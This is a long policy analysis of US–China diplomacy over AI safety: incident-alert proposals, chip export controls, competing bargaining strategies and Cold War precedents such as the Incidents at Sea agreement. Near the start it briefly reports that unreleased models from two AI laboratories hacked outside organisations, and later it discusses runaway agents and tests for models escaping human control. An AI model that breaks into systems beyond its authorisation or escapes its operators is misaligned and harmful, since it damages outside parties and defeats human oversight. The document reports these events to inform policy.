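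In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that unreleased models had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Both laboratories paused training on new models, strengthened safeguards and then largely resumed. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow the most advanced work, and both companies later endorsed the letter. State attorneys general began investigating OpenAI.

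The incidents clearly worried the industry, but their effect on the White House is less clear. Trump called fears about AI a hoax in early September, Stan reported, and his administration rejected the companies' calls to slow down. But Washington did want to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI, and it proposed asking laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress. Its September proposal for incident alerts also closely fits the July events. The administration seems to have wanted more from Beijing on accidents but no limits on development.

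### Whether Beijing has become keener

Some evidence suggests that China has also come to want these talks more. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Center for American Progress pointed to a less noticed passage in Xi's speech launching a new World AI Cooperation Organization, where he said countries should take AI's risks seriously and keep it "always under human control". Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks.

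The Center for American Progress also offers a motive. It argues that Chinese leaders probably think they can control their own laboratories and worry more that an American company will rush out a model nobody can control. An AI agent that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. No Chinese official has confirmed this American inference, but it is plausible because the July incidents happened in American laboratories. Chinese researchers also had few ways to study the danger. Semafor, citing The New York Times, noted that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese research institute access to Mythos.

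Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that gave a clearer sign of what Beijing wanted. Many observers took it as a list of Chinese terms for the talks. CCTV asked the two countries to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and raised the possibility of joint testing for the most harmful AI abilities. It also said that Washington should show that its rules bind American companies before asking anything of Chinese ones. These conditions concern AI itself and do not link the talks to Taiwan or trade. The condition about American companies would also be fairly easy to meet, because Washington was already restricting American models. But Washington kept the framework for those restrictions secret, so Beijing could not check them.

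There is also good evidence on the other side. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A government deeply worried about American accidents might have welcomed the companies' offer to slow down. But Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and wanted to keep the chip restrictions to prevent one. Guo could reject this proposal and still fear an accident. His reply shows that Beijing did not want a slowdown that would leave China permanently behind, but it is weaker evidence of how much Beijing wanted talks.

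According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts also worry that joint testing could let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies, that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, and that a later US administration or Congress would undo whatever the two sides agreed. Sheehan added that the Chinese government has made AI safety a higher priority but has not yet decided what it thinks, and that it fears terrorists with AI weapons much less than Americans do. Gewirtz disagreed about terrorism because he thinks the party constantly plans for the worst case.

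Chinese demand for talks has probably risen since 2024, mostly for protection against accidents caused by others. It's much less clear that it has risen as much as American demand did after Mythos. Washington raised the subject first in 2026, as it had under Biden.

### Trump and Bessent sound indifferent

American leaders have not sounded like the eager side. Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hours before he met Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. That account made him seem keener than his own statements had, and the White House had not published its own version by the next morning.

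Bessent has been less consistent. In May he ranked future talks on AI among the three most important results of the Beijing summit, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That kind of boast lets the other side see what it could take away. In early September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, and that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. A week later he told Curi and Caputo that Washington was "open" to discussing shared risks, and stressed that America remained the leader. By then Washington was preparing its own proposals for the meeting, so "open" understated its interest.

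Some of this may be deliberate, because a government that wants talks has good reason to sound indifferent to them. But Trump and Bessent were also speaking to American voters, investors and companies, and Trump may mean what he says. Outsiders can't tell from the words alone which of these explanations applies.

Chinese observers may also misread American interest. Bessent says Washington can hold talks because it is ahead. But some Chinese analysts told Americans in Track II meetings that the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. An official who believes this would see an American request for talks as a sign of weakness and might demand more in return for agreeing.

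Washington's actual concessions are a better test, and so far it doesn't seem to have made any on chips. Bessent said in November that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on them, according to AsiaOne, and the dialogue went ahead. The two governments may now value the talks more equally than in 2024, or Beijing may have decided again that it gives up little by attending. Washington may instead have made concessions in the tariff and farm deals that the same officials were negotiating, where outsiders couldn't distinguish a concession made for AI talks from one made for soybean sales.

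### Ways to lower the price

Washington could request only things that Beijing has its own reasons to do, and ask for nothing it would make concessions to get. Sheehan, for example, said that Chinese laboratories test their models for extreme risks much less than American ones do, and that the United States would be safer if China tested more for the sake of its own security. Under his proposal, American experts could share general information about how they test, without any joint testing. Beijing could hardly demand concessions in return for accepting help. But methods for detecting a dangerous ability can also help a laboratory build it, so the information would have to stay quite general. Washington would also have to give up on anything Beijing does not already want, which rules out most binding commitments.

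This approach depends on Beijing believing that Washington won't make concessions in exchange for talks. After the 2023 fentanyl deal, Chinese negotiators have reason to test that promise when the danger becomes serious.

A better approach may be to make the talks more valuable to Beijing. If the less eager side's value rises from 4 to 8 in the example, the payment falls from 3 to 1 and the total gain grows from 14 to 18. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has said that a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what American laboratories are seeing. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting Chinese officials ask questions. The briefing would embarrass OpenAI and might reveal something about its models,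 but unlike bluffing, it would give Beijing specific evidence of the accident it may already fear.

Washington can also choose subjects that matter about equally to both sides. Human control of nuclear weapons was one, and the Shenzhen agreement on military AI is probably another, though it is too loose to have required a concession from either side. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals is less balanced if Sheehan is right that Americans worry about it more. Warnings about runaway agents may matter more to China, since the July incidents began in American laboratories and a Chinese official might expect China to receive more warnings than it sends.

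Pairing two subjects that the sides value unequally can even out the benefits. If one is worth 10 to Washington and 4 to Beijing, and the other is worth 4 to Washington and 10 to Beijing, a package of both is worth 14 to each, and neither needs to make a further concession. This bargain stays within AI, but if one side fails to deliver its part, the other may withhold its own. For example, if China failed to control a model it had released, Washington might feel entitled to stop sending warnings.

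The most direct remedy is to be ready to leave the talks. Trump's evident lack of enthusiasm makes that readiness credible, as do doubts in Congress, which don't follow party lines. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue. An American negotiator can truthfully say that many people at home would be glad to see the talks end.

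Supporters of the talks can weaken their own side's bargaining position without meaning to. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that the dialogue would serve national security because it shows Americans where Chinese AI is going. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a reasonable argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but in Beijing it would suggest that Americans badly want the talks and that Chinese officials who fear spying are right.

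Being ready to walk away is a reasonable approach to talks on testing methods, which either government could drop for six months without much harm. It is a poor fit for a warning line, because a government that carried out a threat to stop answering would lose its own chance to hear that a foreign AI agent was loose in its hospitals.

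## Whether chip export controls should be part of the AI talks

If Beijing ever wanted something in return for cooperating on AI, it would probably ask for chips. Washington has tried to keep chips out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans left chip export controls out of the New York session in September 2026, when Bessent proposed the alert system. American specialists had been arguing since May about whether chips belong in the talks and whether Washington should keep tightening the controls during them.

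### The rules in force in December 2026

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies may buy, and each sale needs an American licence. The Trump administration opened this route in January 2026 and published the conditions in the Federal Register. A seller must show that the exports will not delay orders from American customers, and it may ship at most half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep banned organisations from using the chips over the internet. Washington has not loosened its controls on newer designs such as Nvidia's B30A, according to Domino Theory.

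In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, told exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. But a Chinese company could rent time on chips that somebody else owned, for example in a Malaysian data centre.

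The newest rule, in force since 19 November, restricts this renting. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that pool their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings.

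Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep those customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think dealers there may pass them on to China. Buyers with an American parent company are largely exempt. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

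The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule, and it may reflect the differences over chips between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also means that Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, runs a department that wrote the latest restriction on Chinese AI companies.

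### Tightening the controls while talking

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help China catch up. According to Domino Theory, he told Politico in May 2026 that Washington should pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". He argued that with a larger lead, the United States could write the AI rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them.

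Anthropic also wants tighter controls but worries more about haste. In a policy memo that month, it argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less checking, and both governments will delay regulation for fear of falling behind. On this view, a company twelve months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still be nine months ahead, while a company three months ahead would lose its whole lead by doing the same.

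However, a lead makes AI safer only if companies use it for testing, and American companies are racing one another. The Center for American Progress describes one race between the two countries and another among the laboratories within each. Chip controls affect only the first. The hacking incidents of July 2026 happened in American laboratories while American models were ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its argument because it competes with Chinese companies, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

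Another gap in McGuire's plan is that China cannot adopt American rules without seeing them, and in September the administration was still keeping its framework for advanced models secret.

### Whether tighter controls sour the talks

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, complained that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks could survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls. He also objected to the language, writing that technical safety talks will be harder if Americans publicly describe Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes.

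For example, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, after his warning, White House officials accused Chinese companies of "adversarial distillation", or training a model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. An engineer from one of those companies would have little reason to explain its testing methods to officials who had just accused it of this.

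The best objection to Triolo's argument is that it could give Beijing a veto over new controls. If every new control endangers the talks, Chinese officials could prevent the next one by threatening to leave, and Washington would have accepted conditional linkage without negotiating it. Beijing has also come to meetings soon after larger shocks. In October 2022 Washington imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips, and five weeks later Xi agreed in Bali to let climate talks resume. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, four weeks before the Woodside summit, where the two presidents agreed to start talks on AI.

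These precedents do not fully answer Triolo, because he predicted that talks would go badly, not that they wouldn't happen. The unproductive Geneva meeting of 2024 fits his prediction fairly well. But the Chinese delegation complained about controls that already existed, so a promise not to add new ones might not have made it more willing to talk.

### Trading chips for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who is also at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip export controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety. In an interview with The Wire China, he called the controls "an act of aggression". He said they had not kept China from building powerful AI, so Washington should be willing to compromise on them.

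Such a trade could proceed in small steps under the January rule. Washington could raise the cap on H200 sales to China from 50 to 60 percent of sales to American customers in return for a Chinese promise, and lower it again if China broke the promise. If American customers bought a million chips, the change would let China buy another 100,000. Small steps limit the risk, but Chinese companies would keep the chips they had already received and use them to train more capable models, which would make the pact's goals harder to achieve.

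Mallaby's reasoning has conflicting implications for trading away the controls. If they have hardly slowed China, Beijing should not concede much to have them lifted. If they have slowed it a lot, Washington would be giving up something valuable. The trade makes sense only if Beijing loses more from the controls than Washington gains. That is possible, since Beijing resents them as an insult as well as for the shortage they cause, and a difference in value leaves room for a deal, as in the example of talks worth 10 to one government and 4 to the other.

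The chips on offer may not be worth much to Beijing either. Chinese companies are ordering few H200s, even though Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. Beijing would probably hold out for newer chips, the ones Washington least wants to sell.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants to keep safety out of bargaining altogether. Under "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. The talks would help each side build safer systems and see how seriously the other takes the dangers, and Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

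He wants the two countries to discuss tests for abilities such as designing new germs or escaping a human operator's control. To avoid teaching anyone how to build these abilities, he would share only techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as a hypothetical one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that finely, so officials would be guessing which techniques qualify. He expects Americans to learn something too, because over four years Chinese regulators have built a system of compulsory registration and testing, with rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots.

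Sheehan does not ask the two governments to trust each other. If a Chinese official said that Beijing was testing for a certain danger, the Americans could not take that on faith, but they could ask which tests the laboratories ran and what result would have alarmed them. Over several meetings, the answers would show whether anyone had thought hard about the problem. They would be evidence of Chinese competence, but only indirect evidence of what China would do.

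Sheehan thinks bargaining would spoil AI safety talks, because making AI safe takes long and sincere effort, which a government won't make just to satisfy another government. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety work for chips, he advises walking away. His point about sincerity is convincing for testing, because a laboratory that tested its models to earn its country more chips would be tempted to choose easy tests, and American officials would struggle to notice.

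Mallaby's trade is most plausible for promises that outsiders can check, because the result would not depend on anyone's enthusiasm. China banned fentanyl drugs in 2019 as part of a bargain, and direct shipments to the United States nearly stopped. The closest equivalent in AI is a promise not to publish the most dangerous models for anyone to download. Foreigners would know within hours if a company broke it. But free downloads are central to China's AI strategy, according to the Center for American Progress, so China would be giving up a lot.

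Downloadable models also show the main weakness of the parallel approach. A Chinese company gains customers by giving its model away, while criminals might use that model against hospitals in Ohio or Brazil. Beijing will act out of self-interest to prevent harm to China but may do much less about harm elsewhere. Sheehan concedes that his modest approach might not be enough.

Chips would be hard to leave out of more ambitious talks. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing the most advanced AI work, and the obvious way to check such a slowdown is to count the chips each laboratory uses. Chinese companies that had obtained chips in breach of American rules would reveal this by reporting their chips. The controls therefore give Beijing a reason to hide the information needed to check a slowdown.

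### What CCTV asked for

Before the New York session, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out terms that show how differently the two governments might separate safety from rivalry. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "what is merely technological competition", in the Geopolitechs translation that the Center for American Progress quotes.

CCTV asked the Americans to stop letting the rivalry intrude on the discussion, which is itself a demand for separation and close to what Bessent says he wants. It seems at odds with Wang Yi's warning to Kerry that an oasis cannot survive in a desert.

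The two governments would apply this distinction to chips differently, however. Washington treats the controls as a security measure. Beijing regards them as competition presented as security, and in November both Chinese ministries that protested the new rule accused the Americans of stretching the idea of national security. Both sides could therefore accept the distinction, with a Chinese negotiator arguing that it obliges Washington to drop the controls and an American arguing that chips are the sort of security matter that should stay outside the talks.

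The United States and China would have a better chance of agreeing if they defined a security threat by what a model does. A model that escapes its developers and attacks a stranger's computers is a threat whichever country built it, and that definition does not involve hardware. The Center for American Progress suggested starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, but warned that either side could always find a way to refuse. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese experts use "loss of control" in many senses.

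CCTV's other condition was that American rules should bind American companies. It wanted Washington to investigate firms such as Anthropic, publish how it identifies dangerous models, and submit that process to outside auditors. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States had already met most of these demands, citing the limits on American models and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028.

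That reading is generous, because CCTV had asked for published rules and outside checks, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. But Washington could publish its own rules without selling China any chips, and lawsuits might force it to do so anyway.

### The test in November 2026

US and Chinese officials held the first meeting of the Board of Trade by video on 13 November. Washington released the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, so that month is the best available test of Triolo's warning.

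Washington had domestic reasons to hurry. Morrison Foerster noted that observers expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's handling of chip smuggling. Ng reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

Beijing protested the rule and threatened countermeasures but did not interfere with the AI talks. On 18 November Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xinhua's account of their meeting covers AI safety but does not mention chips. In one interview, Bessent both announced the understanding on military AI and said that the administration had curtailed remote access.

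China made a more revealing decision on 24 November, when it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use these materials. Beijing had imposed the ban in December 2024, the day after an earlier round of American chip controls, and suspended it for a year from November 2025. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate in the same field as the American rule. A Chinese trade researcher called the extension "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But it lasts only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), so the threat of a renewed ban remains close.

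Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing held back to keep Trump on its side. She said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blame divisions inside his administration for the new curbs and should spend the weeks before the December summit negotiating with the friendlier parts of his team. Bessent's department helped write the rule, which Beijing has to take into account if it counts him among the friendlier officials.

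A single case can rule out a sweeping claim, but it can't easily show which of two modest claims is right. In an illustration with invented numbers, three explanations of Beijing's behavior start out equally likely. The chance of a friendly summit with language on AI three days after a new chip rule is about 5 percent if new curbs always wreck AI talks, 95 percent if Beijing deliberately insulates AI, and 90 percent if Beijing is only protecting its tariff cuts. After such a summit, the probability that curbs always wreck talks falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent. Deliberate insulation rises to 50 percent and the tariff explanation to 47 percent, so the summit barely helps distinguish between those two.

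The summit is also not a good test of Triolo's argument, because two presidents can endorse human control of AI without engineers from the two countries explaining anything to each other. A series of technical sessions would show whether Chinese specialists become more guarded after each new export control.

The rule had not yet hurt many Chinese companies when the presidents met, because existing data centres had 90 days to comply. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, the minerals suspension on 27 January and the data centres' grace period on 17 February. A working session of the AI dialogue in those weeks, attended by testing specialists, would be much better evidence that the two governments can keep chip controls separate from safety talks than anything that happened in Shenzhen.

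## Cold War safety arrangements that outlasted crises

The United States and the Soviet Union kept several safety arrangements going through disputes much worse than the current US–China dispute over chips. The most successful was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for their warships and military aircraft when they met. Admirals from the two navies kept meeting to discuss complaints about each other's ship handling, even after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and a Soviet sentry killed an American officer. American and Chinese officials copied the form of the agreement in 1998, with much less success.

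By the mid-1960s the Soviet navy was large enough to follow American fleets around the world, and crews on both sides harassed each other. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the carrier Essex, killing everyone aboard the bomber.

Washington proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and Moscow did not accept until November 1970, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* recounts that naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev.

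### The rules and the yearly meeting

Most of the rules cover actions a lookout can see. Ships must stay well clear of each other and keep out of the other side's formations. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships, and each navy gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger others. A captain who reports a gun pointing at his ship does not have to prove why the crew aimed it. By contrast, whether a hack broke the 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking depended on the hackers' intent.

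The Soviet negotiators also wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. According to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, the Americans refused, and the text left the distance to commanders' judgement.

The agreement requires crews to signal what they are doing and to warn ships when submarines are exercising nearby, as the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) records. During the first year the two navies worked out coded signals so that a ship could announce, for example, that it was towing survey equipment.

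When a Soviet pilot broke a rule, the US Navy told the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. The Soviet navy complained about American violations through the American attaché in Moscow, so neither navy had to go through a foreign ministry. Delegations led by admirals met once a year, in alternating capitals, to review the year's cases in private. The Americans stamped the paperwork "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", Winkler wrote in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him. An American diplomat who attended two of the meetings called this unheard of in arms control talks.

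The agreement also renews automatically every three years unless one government gives six months' notice. A leader therefore has to act openly to end it, but can let it continue by doing nothing, even when angry at the other government.

### How far incidents fell

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the signing. He takes the figure from another retired officer and does not say who counted the incidents or how they were defined.

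The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Before 1972 the navies had no agreed way to report incidents, so officers may have missed many, and the real fall could have been steeper. But relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, and calmer orders from the top might have reduced harassment without any agreement. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) lists the improving relations as one of three reasons Moscow wanted a deal, along with fear that an incident would escalate and the fact that by then each navy was watching the other in much the same way.

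John Lehman, Navy Secretary under President Ronald Reagan, gave better though less precise evidence in 1985, when he said the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The thaw in US–Soviet relations had ended years before, so it could not explain why the number stayed low. Lehman was also a hawk with little reason to overstate the success of an agreement with Moscow.

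### Five crises and the meetings that followed

The agreement faced its first test 17 months after it was signed, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. The superpowers sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to back their allies, and on 25 October Washington put its forces on worldwide alert. Pedrozo says no serious incidents occurred between the two navies, thanks in part to the agreement.

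*A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004), which draws on Russian memoirs and the diary of a Soviet staff officer, gives a less favourable account. On 19 October the American fleet commander sent his Soviet counterpart a message asking him to obey the agreement and stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The Soviet staff thought American pilots were breaking it just as badly. Naval headquarters in Moscow still ordered the squadron to comply more closely, but the improvement did not last. From 26 October Soviet ships practised attacks using the actual American carriers as targets, which the agreement plainly forbids.

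The rules broke down when both fleets thought war was possible, but the yearly meetings continued. Before the first one, in Washington in May 1973, an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Vice Admiral John Weinel falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it, and Alekseyev spent the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. When Weinel landed in Moscow for the 1974 review, Alekseyev's staff timed the delivery of his bags at a little over four minutes, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

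The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was a harder test, because Washington responded by cutting ties across the relationship. President Jimmy Carter embargoed grain sales, asked the Senate to delay a vote on a nuclear arms treaty and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The next naval review was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980. In April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, and Pentagon officials had already discussed moving it to Vienna.

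According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), legal adviser M. J. Cifrino talked the American side out of postponing an IncSea review. Cifrino argued that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement, and that the Navy could use the review to seek redress for the Harlan County. The delegation went to Moscow on time and showed its displeasure by refusing lavish outings beyond the capital. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

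For the next three years the Americans limited the entertainment around the meetings. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a hardware store in Virginia. The talks stayed cordial and useful. Lehman said in 1983 that complaints made at the reviews had stopped some kinds of Soviet harassment, and that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

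On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The US Navy protested through the channel set up under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, described the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review, an American admiral found the Soviets anxious to repair the damage.

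A political quarrel delayed only one of the US and Soviet navies' reviews, the one due in Washington in May 1985. On 24 March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army officer. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered that the review go ahead without social events, and the Soviet delegation pulled out. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* says he acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Winkler's 2023 article says instead that Weinberger postponed the meeting. The two navies met in November. Weinberger had punished the Soviet army's conduct by restricting a meeting with the Soviet navy, which amounted to a retaliatory suspension.

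In February 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed, and the 1972 agreement covers only the high seas. At the agreement's review that summer, a Soviet admiral protested, and his American counterpart privately agreed that the voyage had been unnecessarily provocative. A joint statement in 1989 settled the legal question.

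Most of these stories come from American officers, who naturally remember the agreement as working. Goldstein and Zhukov give a detailed Russian account of the 1973 crisis, which is also the one in which compliance looks worst. The meeting dates are much firmer evidence than the recollections, and they show one delay of six months in the agreement's first 13 years.

Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The U.S.–Russian reviews continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The two navies met in June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and in July 2018 and July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, then resumed, according to the U.S. Navy. Winkler wrote in December 2023, nearly two years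 into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, that the agreement was still in place. The agreement renews automatically, so its survival is weaker evidence of resilience than the delegation's trip to Moscow in 1980.

### The hotline and the risk reduction centers

The hotline dates from June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages had taken almost 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. The two governments installed teletype machines because written messages let leaders check the text before replying and make translators less likely to make mistakes under pressure.

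Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israel mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that aircraft from a nearby carrier were on their way to help the ship. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to denounce the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A government can therefore use a safety channel to express anger without closing it.

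In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following spring in Washington and Moscow. The centers are staffed day and night to exchange standard notices about missile launches and treaty matters, but the staff do not negotiate. The centers exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In 2013 Washington and Moscow added cyber incidents to the centers' work, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the centers to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The warning was delivered, but Russia's reply was noncommittal.

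The presidents' secure line and the risk reduction centers both still existed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the line was available but not in use. The next day Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, about 30 minutes after warning Washington through the centers. No agreement required Russia to give notice for that type of missile, but it evidently wanted to make sure nobody mistook the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

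### Two arrangements that broke

The Soviet Union and the United States began talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Geneva in 1981. On 23 November 1983, as the first new American missiles reached West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out. It then refused to set a date for resuming the separate talks on long-range weapons. The two governments did not resume nuclear arms negotiations until March 1985.

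The 1984 naval review took place during that gap, and that July the same governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. Nicholson was killed twelve days after the arms talks restarted. This time the missile negotiators carried on, but the admirals missed their meeting. The naval review was technical and obscure, but that did not protect it, because the Defense Secretary could change its arrangements on his own.

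Russia's break with New START was closer to linkage. In August 2022 it barred American inspectors from its missile bases, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, accusing Washington of seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He promised to respect the limits on warheads until the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia also kept notifying Washington of long-range missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. These notifications lowered Russia's own risk of being attacked by mistake.

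### What the survivors had in common

Four conditions seem to have helped these arrangements last. Their subjects were narrow, so quarrels elsewhere rarely affected them. The people who ran the channels also commanded the ships or missiles involved. The channels received little publicity, so closing one sent a weak signal. Finally, both sides were taking similar risks and stood to lose about as much in an accident.

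| Arrangement | Narrow subject | Operators in charge | Little publicity | Equal exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | No, leaders use it | Some | Yes | Still existed in 2024 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the signing | Yes | One review six months late |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continued after 2022 |
| Intermediate-range missile talks, 1981 | No | No | No | No | Soviet walkout, 1983 |
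| New START inspections, 2011 | Yes | Mostly | No | Roughly | Barred in 2022 |

New START met several of these conditions but did not survive. It was narrow, specialists ran the inspections, and both sides had similar arsenals. But it was also a prominent treaty that required each government to let the other's officers onto its bases, so publicity and intrusion may matter more than the other conditions. Five cases are too few to settle this, and the conditions were drawn mainly from arrangements that survived, so they naturally fit those arrangements.

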